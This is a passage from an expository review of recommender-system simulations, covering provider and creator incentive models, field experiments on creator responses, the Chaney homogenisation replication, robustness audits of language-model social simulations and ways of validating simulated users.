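Real providers can also make less, make more or change the subject. Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, simulate all of these. Each provider has a catalogue, a set of topic preferences and a level of satisfaction. In every period it receives

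feedback = μ + η₁ · (number of recommendations) + η₂ · (total user reward)

where μ is negative, so that a provider nobody sees becomes less satisfied. With μ = −1, η₁ = 0.1 and η₂ = 0.2, a provider with five recommendations and a total user reward of 4 gets −1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. Its satisfaction is a function *f* of all the feedback it has ever received. When satisfaction rises, the provider makes new items in proportion to the increase. It also shifts towards the topics that users liked, and it leaves if its satisfaction falls below a threshold. Because satisfaction accumulates, an established provider can survive a bad period that would have finished it in the six-user example.

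The recommender in this simulation, EcoAgent, learns by trial and error to maximise

(1 − λ) · user's long-run utility + λ · provider's uplift

The uplift is the provider's long-run utility if the platform recommends it now, minus its utility if the platform does not. The recommender optimizes only for users when the weight λ is 0, and only for providers when λ is 1. Nobody can observe both utilities, so a neural network predicts each one from the provider's history, once with the recommendation included and once without it.

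Each recommendation affects every provider, because those passed over become less satisfied. Adding up all these effects would take too long on a large platform. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by assuming that being passed over affects a provider in the same way whoever is chosen instead. The total effect then equals a fixed amount plus the chosen provider's uplift, which is how much it gains from being chosen rather than passed over. The recommender can therefore judge the effect of each choice on providers by that uplift alone.

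The experiments simulated 50 users and ten providers, each starting with 20 items, over 20 periods. In the main version, *f* was a logarithm, so extra attention mattered less to providers who already had plenty. A provider's second unit of accumulated feedback adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while its 101st adds only 0.01. EcoAgent therefore favoured struggling providers, and more of them survived. With λ up to about 0.6, users lost little, and at some values they did better than under a recommender that considered only users. With λ closer to 1, users were noticeably worse off, though still better off than with random recommendations.

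When the researchers made *f* a straight line, an extra recommendation was worth as much to a star as to a beginner, and changing λ made hardly any difference. They then kept the straight line but split providers into two groups, with one gaining satisfaction faster than the other. EcoAgent gave more recommendations to the faster group. Total provider utility rose, but fewer providers survived than under the recommender that considered only users. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a platform wanting to keep more providers could instead measure how much a recommendation raises a provider's chance of staying.

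The logarithm is a plausible guess about how people respond to attention, but the paper has no data on real providers to support it. New providers never join this simulation either, and 20 periods is a short time to see whether a more varied catalogue eventually makes up for the poorer matches users accepted earlier.

### Creators who compete for exposure

EcoAgent's providers react to their audience but don't try to work out what the algorithm rewards. Researchers use game theory to model providers who do, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its content while the others keep theirs the same.

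In 2018, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz studied such a game, in which providers try to maximise engagement by offering some items and withholding others. Mladenov and colleagues describe the work as proving that no recommendation policy can have all of a certain set of desirable properties, including a form of fairness. The model is static, so it does not follow providers joining and leaving over time.

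Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, let creators make anything at all. A creator picks a point in taste space for its item, at a fixed distance from the origin, and tries to get as much exposure as possible. If a(u,i) is the affinity between user *u* and creator *i*'s item, then

share of user u's attention = e^(a(u,i)/τ) / Σ_j e^(a(u,j)/τ)

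The number τ controls how much the algorithm explores. When τ is close to zero, each user sees only the best match. When it is large, every item gets almost the same exposure.

One might expect more exploration to encourage variety, because unusual items get more of a chance. Hron and colleagues prove that a high enough τ does the opposite, and a short calculation shows why. If *x* is small, e^x is close to 1 + x. With a large τ and *n* creators, creator *i*'s share of a user's attention is therefore roughly

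1/n + (affinity with i's item − average affinity with all items) / (n · τ)

The creator wants to maximise this share averaged over users, and the only part it controls is its item's average affinity with them. Affinity is the dot product of two lists of numbers, so the average affinity over all users equals the affinity with the average user. The best item is therefore aimed at the average user, even if no such person exists. The same reasoning applies to every creator, so they all make nearly the same thing.

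Suppose that 60 per cent of listeners like only jazz, 40 per cent like only metal, and there are five musicians. A pure jazz record has an affinity of 1 with jazz fans and 0 with metal fans. A crossover record, aimed at the average listener, has affinities of 0.83 and 0.55. If all five musicians make crossovers, each gets 20 per cent of the attention. If one then switches to pure jazz, that musician's share falls to about 19 per cent when τ is 1 but rises to 34 per cent when τ is 0.1.

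With τ at zero, three jazz musicians and two metal musicians form an equilibrium in which each gets 20 per cent and every listener has a perfect match. In this game, spreading exposure more widely can remove providers' incentive to make niche content, an effect that a simulation with a fixed catalogue would miss. In a threshold model, wider exposure may instead keep niche providers from leaving.

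Hron and colleagues propose using the game to check an algorithm before launch. In their tests on data from MovieLens and the music site LastFM, the diversity of the content creators would make depended strongly on how much the algorithm explored. But the model assumes that creators know everything about users and rivals, and can place their items exactly where they want. Hron and colleagues think the assumption of full control is probably the least realistic, although popular YouTubers have detailed statistics and can learn by trial and error. There may also be no equilibrium in which every creator settles on one kind of item. Creators may keep changing what they make indefinitely, in which case the result of a simulation depends on when it stops.

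Quality is fixed in this game, but Jagadeesan and colleagues studied a similar one in 2022 in which better content costs more to make. As Hron and colleagues describe it, a creator receives its exposure minus quality^β, where β sets how steeply costs rise. Doubling quality doubles the cost when β is 1 and multiplies it by eight when β is 3. Jagadeesan and colleagues used the game to study when creators divide into genres and when they can make a profit. A modeller needs a cost of this kind to find out whether a policy will lead to better content, and not just different content.

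### Creators played by language models

All these models reduce a video or article to a few numbers. A language model can instead write the article, or at least plan it. Lin and colleagues describe CreAgent, a 2025 system for testing recommenders over long periods, in which language models play both the creators and the users of a platform like YouTube. *Beyond Static Testbeds* presents RecInter, a simulator in which likes, reviews and purchases change an item's attributes during a run, and simulated merchants can reply.

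Zhang and colleagues built a short-video simulator in which a language model takes a creator's profile, recent results and current trends and returns a campaign plan with themes, hashtags and captions. They give this planner to 0, 20, 50 or 100 per cent of creators, and the rest use a simpler method. Varying the share matters because creators compete for limited attention. If the 20 per cent with the planner gain viewers only at the expense of the other 80 per cent, we cannot infer from their success what would happen if everyone used it.

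In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) ran games in which four or five authors wrote short documents for the same search query. After every round, the authors saw the ranking and the other documents, then revised their own. The researchers compared games played by language models with an earlier competition in which groups of four students played for seven rounds.

Both students and language models imitated the winners, and their documents grew more alike. The language models' documents were more similar to one another than the students' were throughout. Human graders gave the language models' top documents 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3 for quality, and the students' about 2.1. The best student in a group won 2.6 times as many rounds as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for the best language model. Every author in a language-model game was the same small model with a different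 persona, which probably explains much of the similarity. A simulation built this way could understate how far a few talented or determined creators pull ahead of the rest.

Overall, the results depended more on which language model played the authors than on which ranking algorithm was used. In five-author games with Google's Gemma, only about half the documents were still distinct by the end, and the authors copied more than those played by Meta's Llama. Telling Llama not to copy kept more documents distinct but lowered their quality and relevance. Simulated creators are therefore hard to use for comparing recommendation policies, because the difference between two policies could be smaller than the difference between two language models. However, the three algorithms tested all ranked documents by their similarity to the query, and a policy designed to protect variety might have had a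 larger effect.

Creators who optimise for an algorithm may also make its ranking a worse guide to quality. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this over 20 rounds with documents from six fields, including shopping, books and news. In each round, one language model ranked the documents. A statistical model then picked the five features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top tenth. A second language model rewrote about 29 per cent of the remaining documents to have more of those features, and a third judged quality every five rounds.

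At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better, but this correlation had weakened in all six fields by the end. It fell by 0.07 on average, with the largest drop for web pages, from 0.20 to 0.10. When the researchers instead had documents rewritten towards randomly chosen features, the correlation hardly changed for shopping and debate. For news it fell by 0.04, compared with 0.10 in the main experiment, so rewriting of any kind may account for part of the drop in that field.

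The documents' average quality stayed about the same in several fields and rose in shopping. The documents also did not become much more alike, unlike those in Mordo and colleagues' games. One likely reason is that players in those games could read and copy whole documents, while the CHASE rewriter received only a few target features. Whether simulated competition makes content uniform may therefore depend on how much of one another's work creators can see.

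Creators optimise how they present their content as well as the content itself. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) replays real search requests through a simulated market of a hundred websites, some of which keep rewriting the short profiles that attract visitors. The documents never change in the simulation, so a site can become more visible without offering anything better. The rewriting harmed the ecosystem, and a different way of allocating opportunities among the sites improved welfare by 2.01 points.

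### How real creators respond

Field experiments can test some of these assumptions. The most basic is that creators make more when they get more attention. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) reports that LinkedIn members who receive more feedback tend to post more later. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because enthusiastic members may both post more and attract more feedback.

*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which Facebook showed the posts of a randomly chosen 2 per cent of producers to more of their followers. These producers received 26 per cent more likes and 9 per cent more comments than a control group, but posted only 0.19 per cent more. If losing likes worked the same way as gaining them, a producer who lost half of them would post about 0.4 per cent less, whereas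 a provider in the six-user example stops altogether after losing one of its two users.

Creators responded more strongly at Kwai, a short-video platform with more than 10 million of them. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that picks 200 viewers for each new video, favouring people likely to respond to it. The researchers split both creators and viewers between the test groups. The number of creators posting on a given day rose gradually and after 21 days was 2.9 per cent higher than under the old system. Watch time and the number of active users did not fall.

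Chen and colleagues also calculate that a 1 per cent increase in the number of new videos reaching a given audience went with a 0.13 per cent increase in active creators. At Facebook, a 1 per cent increase in likes went with an increase of about 0.007 per cent in posting. The two tests measured different things, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that a modeller can't apply the strength of the response on one platform to another.

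The kind of attention that drives a provider model also matters. Creators on Kwai can see likes and comments but not how long people watch, so a model driven by total watch time would have them reacting to something they never see. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a platform may know why a creator's work did badly when the creator does not, which can lead the creator to make poor decisions about what to produce next. Simulated creators who always move towards what users want may therefore adapt better than real creators do.

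Providers also differ in how much they respond to engagement. Lada and colleagues trained a model to predict which providers would post more if they got more engagement, then used the model's most important features to split providers into two groups. Posting rose by about 1.5 per cent in the more responsive group and 0.1 per cent in the other, though both estimates are uncertain. This is evidence against modelling every provider with the same rule. Facebook later used such predictions in its ranking to favour the providers who would respond most. In EcoAgent's simulation with two groups, fewer providers survived when the more responsive group was favoured, but Lada and colleagues do not report how many providers stopped posting.

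EcoAgent's assumption that providers don't care who else the platform recommends looks doubtful. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report an eight-day experiment in January 2021 on a large video platform whose users both watch and post. For a random 10 per cent of users, the platform stopped recommending some of its most popular creators, who made up less than 0.05 per cent of all creators. These users spent 1.34 per cent less time watching than a control group but uploaded 2.71 per cent more videos. Their own videos did not become more popular, so extra attention cannot explain the increase.

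Zeng and colleagues think that seeing very popular creators makes users feel the competition is too strong. The users may also have had more time to post because they were watching less. Either way, how much they posted depended on whom the platform recommended to them. The researchers' model of how users divide their time between watching and posting reproduced the results of the experiment. However, they fitted it to data from the same eight days, so this agreement does not show that the model would predict the effects of a different change.

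None of these experiments measured how small an audience has to become before a creator gives up. They mostly gave creators more attention, and people may react more strongly to losing an audience than to gaining one. Kwai's count of active creators also doesn't distinguish between someone who takes a day off and someone who has left for good. The tests lasted at most about three weeks, while a creator with a shrinking audience might carry on for months. The viability threshold, which decides the result in the six-user example, is still mostly a guess.

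## Running the feedback loop and testing whether the result is robust

To run the feedback loop, the modeller has to set rules for the users and providers, and also decide how the run begins, how often to retrain the recommender, what to compare the results with and how to measure them. Changing one of these choices has been enough to reverse a conclusion.

### Setting up a run

A recommender needs data before it can personalise its suggestions. Some modellers start from real records, such as the roughly 100,000 film ratings from 610 MovieLens users used in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach, 2022). Others use a start-up period in which simulated users choose from random suggestions. If this period is short, the recommender's early estimates will be poor, and the choices it then learns from will partly reflect its own mistakes.

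The retraining schedule determines how often the recommender responds to the behaviour it causes. A recommender trained only once cannot respond at all, so modellers can use it to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the loop. Ghanem and colleagues retrained their recommender every 100 steps, while modellers in many other simulations retrain after every step.

The results also depend on whether new items enter the catalogue. If the catalogue is fixed and nobody consumes the same item twice, users gradually run out of good items, and their utility falls under any policy. If new items arrive, the modeller has to decide how users find them, because an algorithm that ranks items by past popularity would leave them at the bottom of the list.

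The results are easier to interpret when the algorithm is compared with a random recommender, which ignores users' tastes, and an ideal one, which ranks items by each user's true utility. Only a simulation can provide that true utility. Suppose average utility is 40 with random recommendations, 70 with ideal ones and 61 with the algorithm under test. The algorithm has achieved 21 of the 30 points between random and ideal, or 70 per cent. But the ideal policy is still myopic. In the six-user example it would drive provider C out of business, so another policy could produce higher utility in the long run.

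A random seed is a number that fixes all of a program's random draws, so that anyone can repeat the run exactly. Modellers run a simulation with many seeds to find out how much of a result is due to chance, and they can compare policies more precisely if they test every policy on the same seeds. Suppose average utility varies between simulated worlds with a standard deviation of 10, but the difference between two policies within one world has a standard deviation of only 2. With ten separate worlds for each policy, the estimated difference has a typical error of about 4.5. If both policies run in the same ten worlds, the error is about 0.6. Extra seeds reduce this random error, but they don't correct a mistaken rule that every run shares.

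The researcher should also choose the outcome measures before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to compute twenty measures and report only the most striking. If a policy had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty passed the usual 5 per cent significance test would still be 64 per cent.

### More alike, but no better off

Chaney and colleagues built one of the first simulations to study what happens when a recommender learns from behaviour it has already influenced. Each item has a total utility V for each user, between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the item's attributes match the user's preferences and never changes. This utility has two parts:

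V = P + Q

P = η · V

P is the part the user can judge in advance, Q is the part they discover only by consuming the item, and η is the share they know in advance. Users follow the maximising rule described earlier but can judge items only by P, so they pick the item with the highest value of

rank^(−0.8) · P

Everyone consumes exactly one item per step and never repeats an item.

The simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at every step. The researchers compared four standard algorithms with the random and ideal policies:

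- popularity, which gives everyone the same list of most-consumed items
- content filtering, which matches the attributes of items to each user's past choices
- matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from patterns in everybody's choices
- social filtering, which recommends what a user's contacts have consumed

They mixed new items into every list, to represent things that people find for themselves, and averaged the results over ten seeds. They also had to break ties in the rankings at random, because otherwise the random recommender gained an early advantage by showing users a wider variety of items.

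The researchers ran the simulation on two schedules. In one, users spent the first 50 steps choosing from the newest items in random order, the algorithms trained once, and the simulation continued for another 50 steps. In the other, this start-up period lasted ten steps, and the algorithms then retrained at each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the person the algorithm considered most similar and computed the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed. They then subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal policy. After a single training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal policy, but the difference soon faded. With constant retraining, all four algorithms made users more alike than the ideal policy did, and the difference kept growing.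 When the researchers paired users at random instead, popularity had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest.

Utility did not rise with this similarity. The users who did worst compared with the ideal policy tended to be those who had become most like their partners. Chaney and colleagues interpret this as a sign that homogenisation pushes some people into poor choices. But if an algorithm estimates someone's tastes wrongly, its recommendations will suit them poorly and will also make their consumption resemble that of users who do have the estimated tastes. The correlation could therefore arise even if becoming more alike did no harm in itself.

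In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to correct for the recommender's influence raised utility and reduced homogenisation under constant retraining. This suggests that part of the problem lies in how the algorithms learn from data shaped by their own recommendations.

### What could the recommender have added?

The simulated users knew 98 per cent of an item's utility, on average, before they chose it. The paper's settings imply that this share varied by only about 0.3 percentage points from item to item. Users could therefore nearly always tell which of two items was better, and a recommender could reveal very little to them about an item's quality.

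The recommender could still change which items got these users' attention. Under the choice rule, an item in tenth place receives 16 per cent of the attention that the top item receives. Suppose the top item is worth 0.1 to a user and the tenth is worth 0.5. The scores are 0.098 and 0.078, so the user picks the top item, even though they know the tenth is worth five times as much. A recommender could help these users by moving good items up the list and harm them by moving those items down.

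Real people often choose a film knowing little more than its title and poster, and recommendations can help them discover something they would not have expected to like. The result about utility therefore applies best to people who already know what they want and only need help finding it. To test other cases, the simulation would have to lower the share of utility that users know from 98 per cent and also vary it between items, so that some turn out much better or worse than they look. Lowering the share alone would not be enough, because users who knew exactly half the utility of every item would still rank the items correctly.

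### One line of code

Lucherini and colleagues, who developed T-RECS at Princeton, first checked whether Chaney and colleagues' result would hold up in a new program. They rebuilt the simulation from the published description, without the original code, and ran 400 trials for each algorithm and schedule. Using the original measure, they found the same overall pattern, with much more homogenisation under constant retraining. Each trial ran for 100 steps. The original paper mentions 1,000 time intervals, but each of its two schedules adds up to 100.

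Changing one line of code so that the program paired users by their true tastes reversed the result for two of the algorithms, matrix factorisation and content filtering. Winecoff and colleagues also report that, with this change, the ideal policy made users far more alike than random recommendations did.

A small example shows how the choice of pairs can reverse the result. Ana and Ben both love jazz, and Cleo loves folk, but the algorithm has confused Ana's tastes with Cleo's. Each of them consumes ten items.

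| Pair | Items shared under the algorithm | Items shared under the ideal policy | Difference in Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cleo (paired by estimated tastes) | 6 | 1 | 0.43 − 0.05 = +0.38 |
| Ana and Ben (paired by true tastes) | 4 | 8 | 0.25 − 0.67 = −0.42 |

Pairing users by estimated tastes selects people the algorithm treats alike, so their overlap will probably be higher than it should be. If users are paired by true tastes instead, the algorithm's mistakes will probably reduce their overlap, because an ideal system would treat them alike. The first definition is useful for testing whether an algorithm lumps different people together, and the second for testing whether like-minded people still find the same things. Neither measures welfare. In this example, Ana and Ben have become less alike because the algorithm is serving Ana badly.

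Winecoff and colleagues say the replication took months, even though the original paper described its methods in detail. Coding choices that seemed minor often had surprisingly large effects on the outcome.

### Why four studies of filter bubbles disagree

A filter bubble forms when a recommender shows someone an ever narrower range of content that matches their existing interests. Winecoff and colleagues compare four simulations of this process, published between 2018 and 2020. Chaney's and Mansoury's teams attributed filter bubbles to the algorithm's feedback loop, while Jiang's and Aridor's teams attributed them to users' own preferences and behaviour.

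| Study | What the researchers compared | Effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney | The items consumed by pairs of users | Makes users more alike than an ideal system would |
| Mansoury | Each user's tastes with their earlier tastes, and men's tastes with women's | Strengthens the bias towards popular items and away from a minority's interests |
| Jiang | One user's interests at different times | Changes how fast interests narrow |
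| Aridor | The items one user consumes in successive periods | Prevents narrowing that would happen without it |

Some of these results are compatible. If one person reads only about football and another only about cookery, and a recommender starts showing both the same mixture of football, cookery and politics, each may read more widely while the two become more alike. Aridor's team found something similar when they added a measure of overlap between users. Recommendations kept individuals from narrowing their range but made different people's consumption more similar.

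The user models also differ. Jiang's users like an item more each time they interact with it. Aridor's users vary in how much they dislike risk, and consuming one item changes what they believe about other items. The simulations by Chaney's and Mansoury's teams have no such biases. We can't tell from the published results whether these biases explain the disagreement, because the studies also define items differently and use different recommenders. Winecoff and colleagues want researchers to agree on a few core measures and report them in every study. A more direct test would put all four user models in one simulator, compute every measure on every run, and change one component at a time.

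### Trust, profit and popularity over time

The loop can also change how well a recommender works. *Consumption and performance* (Zhang, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2020) simulated people who relied on recommendations to different degrees. The more people relied on the system, the less useful it generally became over time, which the researchers call the performance paradox. This is probably because someone who consumes only what the system suggests gives it little information about everything else.

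The paradox doesn't necessarily mean that users are worse off. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) reports that heavier reliance on recommendations in that simulation made the items people consumed more relevant over time, even as consumption became less diverse and gains in the system's accuracy shrank. How harmful the loop looks therefore depends on whether researchers measure the recommender's performance or what users get from it. Zhang and colleagues also found an exception when people combined personalised recommendations with popular items. Relevance then improved substantially because good items rose to the top, which did not happen when people went by popularity alone.

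Ghanem and colleagues studied a platform that is tempted to recommend whatever earns it the most money. It ranks films by

score = ω · predicted rating + (1 − ω) · profit

where ω is the weight on the consumer's interests. Suppose film A has a predicted rating of 4.5 and a profit of 1, film B has 4.2 and 4, and film C has 3.5 and 5. With ω at 1 the platform recommends A, with ω at 0.9 it recommends B (4.18 against 4.15 for A), and with ω at 0.5 it recommends C.

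Consumers are satisfied if a film is among the best quarter of those they have not yet seen. Their trust is the share of their experiences that were good, with each experience weighted by the square of its distance from what they expected. A film that falls one point short therefore counts four times as much as one that falls half a point short. Consumers buy less often when their trust declines.

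Ranking by profit alone earned more at first than ranking by predicted rating alone, but had earned about 26 per cent less after 1,000 steps. Combining the two, with a weight of either 0.9 or 0.5 on ratings, earned about 20 per cent more than ratings alone. The two mixtures were equally profitable, but trust was significantly lower with equal weights and had been declining for most of the run, so their profits might well have diverged in a longer simulation.

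The researchers then varied how much people were influenced by others' opinions on social media. With ω at 0.9, the 20 per cent advantage remained at every level of influence. With equal weights, the advantage fell to about 15 per cent when influence was weak and 9 per cent when it was strong. The loss from ranking by profit alone was 26 per cent with no influence, 8 per cent with weak influence and 17 per cent with strong influence. The order of the strategies was therefore more stable than the size of the differences between them.

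The researchers kept two important assumptions in all these runs. A film's true value to a consumer was the recommender's own predicted rating plus a little noise, so the recommender could never be badly wrong about anyone's tastes. They also drew each film's profit at random, regardless of whether people liked it. If the most profitable films on a real platform were also the most popular, pursuing profit would harm consumers less.

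Holzleitner and colleagues examined popularity bias, the tendency to favour items that are already popular. They ran several kinds of algorithm, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to neural networks, on four datasets of films, music and consumer reviews. They also tested two ways of reordering the recommendations, each at four strengths. One promotes less popular items, defined as those outside the smallest group of items that accounts for 80 per cent of consumption. The other matches the mix of popular and obscure items to each person's history.

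Some algorithms increased popularity bias and reduced diversity as the loop continued. Both kinds of reordering had lasting benefits with suitable settings. The neural models were sometimes less accurate than older methods but did well on popularity bias and on the range of items they recommended.

The study tested a broad range of algorithms but only one very simple model of users. All simulated users pick at random from a list of 30 items and give the chosen item about four stars. They can't be disappointed by an obscure item, and they never leave. The study is therefore good evidence that reordering can keep changing which items get recommended, but it provides almost no evidence about whether users would welcome the change.

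### A procedure for testing robustness

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that boosting small providers raises users' long-run utility, as in the RecSim NG example. The following steps would show how much that claim depends on the simulation's design.

1. State the claim and decide what would count against it. The researcher might require a gain of at least 5 per cent in average utility with no loss for the worst-off tenth of users. It is best to do this before the main runs.

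2. Sweep the parameters. The researcher varies each uncertain number over a plausible range, including how strongly providers respond to their audience and how sharply users' choices respond to quality. Five parameters with three values each need only 11 settings if they change one at a time, but 243 if the researcher tests every combination. The full set is more informative, because a boost might fail only when providers respond weakly and users are also very selective. A random sample of combinations is a cheaper compromise.

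3. Swap whole families of models. A sweep can change a provider's viability threshold but cannot show what happens if providers have no threshold and simply make a little less. The researcher should replace the choice rule, the rule for changing tastes, the provider model and the ranking algorithm in turn.

4. Reword the prompts, if language models play any of the parts. The new versions should have the same meaning but a different format, order or choice of words.

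5. Change the language model, and repeat the comparison with models from several developers.

6. Report where the claim fails. "The boost helps only if providers cut output by at least 5 per cent when their audience falls by 10 per cent" is more useful than an average over all the runs, because it names something that a platform could measure.

Ye and colleagues offer a similar checklist, called an audit card, for simulations built on language models. It separates changes that correspond to something in the world from changes that affect only the implementation. If a result depends on how strongly providers respond to their audience, the researcher can limit the claim to platforms where they respond that strongly. The claim can't be limited in this way if the result depends on whether a prompt uses bullet points, because prompt formatting doesn't correspond to anything on a real platform.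 The card has four possible verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive.

### The same persona in a different format

Ye and colleagues tested how much such details matter with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. Both players were copies of the same language model with the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff. Rewriting the persona from a paragraph into bullet points lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but changed it by only about 1 percentage point with DeepSeek V3.2.

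*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same team, confirmed this. It also compared games between two models with games against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating. The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, regardless of direction.

| Model | Prose to bullets, two models | Prose to bullets, fixed strategies | Prose to table, two models | Prose to table, fixed strategies |
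|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

GPT-5.2's cooperation differed by 74 points between the bullet points and the table, even though the two contain almost exactly the same phrases. The slight differences in wording between the paragraph and the bullet points therefore probably don't explain the result.

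Testing an agent alone also did not reliably predict how sensitive the whole simulation would be. For GPT-5.2, interaction between two agents nearly tripled the effect of bullet points but almost eliminated the effect of a table. So even if one simulated viewer behaves sensibly alone, a modeller cannot assume that a population of viewers will behave sensibly when their choices affect one another.

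The team's second simulation is closer to a recommender ecosystem. A hundred agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation spend 15 rounds posting, reposting and replying on a social network. In the first paper, with GPT-5.2, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten strengthened the echo chamber. The share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 54.2 to 56.8 per cent. Stance assortativity, which is 0 if agents mix at random and 1 if they interact only with their own side, rose from 0.247 to 0.277.

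In the larger study this effect nearly vanished for GPT-5.2. Assortativity rose by 0.001, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.021, which excludes the original estimate of 0.030. How often agents became active had made no significant difference in the first paper, but it mattered in all four models in the second. Given these changes, the results of a robustness audit may themselves need replicating. Only the second paper corrected its significance tests for the number of comparisons, but that cannot explain why the GPT-5.2 estimate shrank so much.

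The format of the persona mattered here too. When the researchers changed GPT-5.2's personas from bullet points to prose, the agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time but interacted with the same person only 55 per cent of the time. Assortativity fell by 0.194, several times the original effect of doubling the feed. Anyone checking only how often agents post or reply would have missed this almost completely. The change to prose lowered the share of interactions within the same side by 5.1 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but raised it by 7.2 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

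The researchers also varied conditions that do have real-world counterparts. When the initial network had few links between like-minded agents, 46 per cent of GPT-5.2 agents' interactions were with their own side. With more such links, the figure was about 54 per cent. If an echo chamber means that most interactions are within one side, one formed only in the networks with more of these links. Putting agents with different opinions in the best-connected positions changed the strength of the echo chamber, but most interactions stayed within one side in every case.

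### Objections to robustness audits

Simulations with language models need their own robustness checks because prompts add a huge number of choices whose effects are hard to predict. Every empirical method is sensitive to something. Surveys depend on who answers them, and older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues accept this, but point out that other fields have developed standard checks for their weaknesses. In a multiverse analysis, for example, social scientists repeat an analysis under many reasonable sets of choices.

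A more serious objection is that language models are not people, so simulations should only be used to suggest hypotheses, and even robust results are not evidence about human behaviour. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers already use such simulations to test policies for platforms and public health. They think a claim that passes an audit deserves more weight than one that does not, though less than a study of people.

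An audit is better at showing that a claim is fragile than at showing that it is true, because different models learn from similar text and may agree with one another while being wrong about people. For example, Agent4Rec and SimUSER both overstated the satisfaction of active users, so comparing the two systems would not have revealed the error.

The last objection is the amount of computation required. One run of the echo-chamber simulation needs about 450 calls to a language model, since 100 agents are each active 30 per cent of the time for 15 rounds. Thirty runs need 13,500 calls, and thirty runs for each of three prompt versions on each of four models need 162,000. Ye and colleagues answer that weaker claims need lighter audits. They suggest giving priority to the choices most closely connected to the claimed mechanism, testing a meaningful range of each, and listing what remains untested.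 Simulations that use formulas for their users need far less computation, so a modeller could test thousands of settings with formulas first, then use language models only for the few settings where the conclusion seems likely to change.

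## Comparing simulated users with real ones

Because a robustness audit can miss an error that every version of a simulation shares, researchers also need data from real people. They can use the data to check, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, whether simulated users:

- look plausible to a judge, either a person or a language model
- take the same next action as a real user in the same situation
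- produce sessions with the same patterns, such as their length and sequence of actions
- show the same differences between groups, such as frequent and occasional buyers
- add up to the same totals, such as the overall click rate
- respond as real users do when the platform changes its policy

The order is only rough, because a simulator can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. Suppose half of a platform's users click on 30 per cent of what they see and the other half on 10 per cent. A simulator in which everybody clicks on 20 per cent matches the overall click rate but not the rate of either group.

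AlignUSER, a simulator from a team at Woven by Toyota, does well on the first three tests. It learns from browsing records to predict which page will follow each action. For each decision a real person made, it also generates three alternatives, and a language model explains why the person's choice was better and suited them more. The simulator trains on these explanations together with the real actions. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) tested it on recorded shopping sessions. GPT-4o rated its sessions 4.31 out of 5 for human likeness, compared with 3.15 for Agent4Rec. AlignUSER predicted the exact next action 51 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for SimUSER. It visited 5.1 pages per session, while real shoppers visited 5.3.

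The training method assumes that people choose well. If someone bought a gadget on impulse and regretted it, the simulator would still learn a sensible-sounding reason for the purchase, so its explanations are poor evidence about welfare.

A simulator that closely matches recorded sessions may still be of little use for choosing between two policies, because that choice depends on the difference between them. Suppose real users click on 5.0 per cent of items under the old policy and 5.5 per cent under a new one. One simulator gives 5.0 per cent under both, and another gives 8.0 and 8.5. The first matches the old records perfectly but would lead the platform to think the new policy makes no difference. The second overstates both rates by 3 percentage points but correctly shows an increase of 0.5 points. Only the last test on the list measures the difference between policies.

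### Taste or position

Matching a click log is not enough to show that simulated users behave like real ones. For example, a platform might show item A first and item B second, with A getting 60 per cent of clicks and B getting 30 per cent. Several explanations fit these figures equally well but predict different results if the platform swaps the items.

| Explanation | Clicks on A and B with A first | Clicks on A and B with B first |
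|---|---|---|
| People like A twice as much, and position makes no difference | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| People like both equally, and second place halves attention | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| People like A 1.4 times as much, and second place loses 30 per cent of attention | 2 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |

If *r* is how much more people like A than B, and *p* is the attention that second place gets as a share of first place, then

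clicks on A / clicks on B, with A first = r / p

clicks on A / clicks on B, with B first = r · p

The log shows only that r / p is 2. It doesn't determine the second ratio, and another million records with A in first place wouldn't either. A simulator built on any of the three explanations could pass the first five tests on these records, but at most one of the three could correctly predict the result of the swap.

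A recommender that mistakes position for taste will keep showing A first, and the feedback loop will then seem to prove it right.

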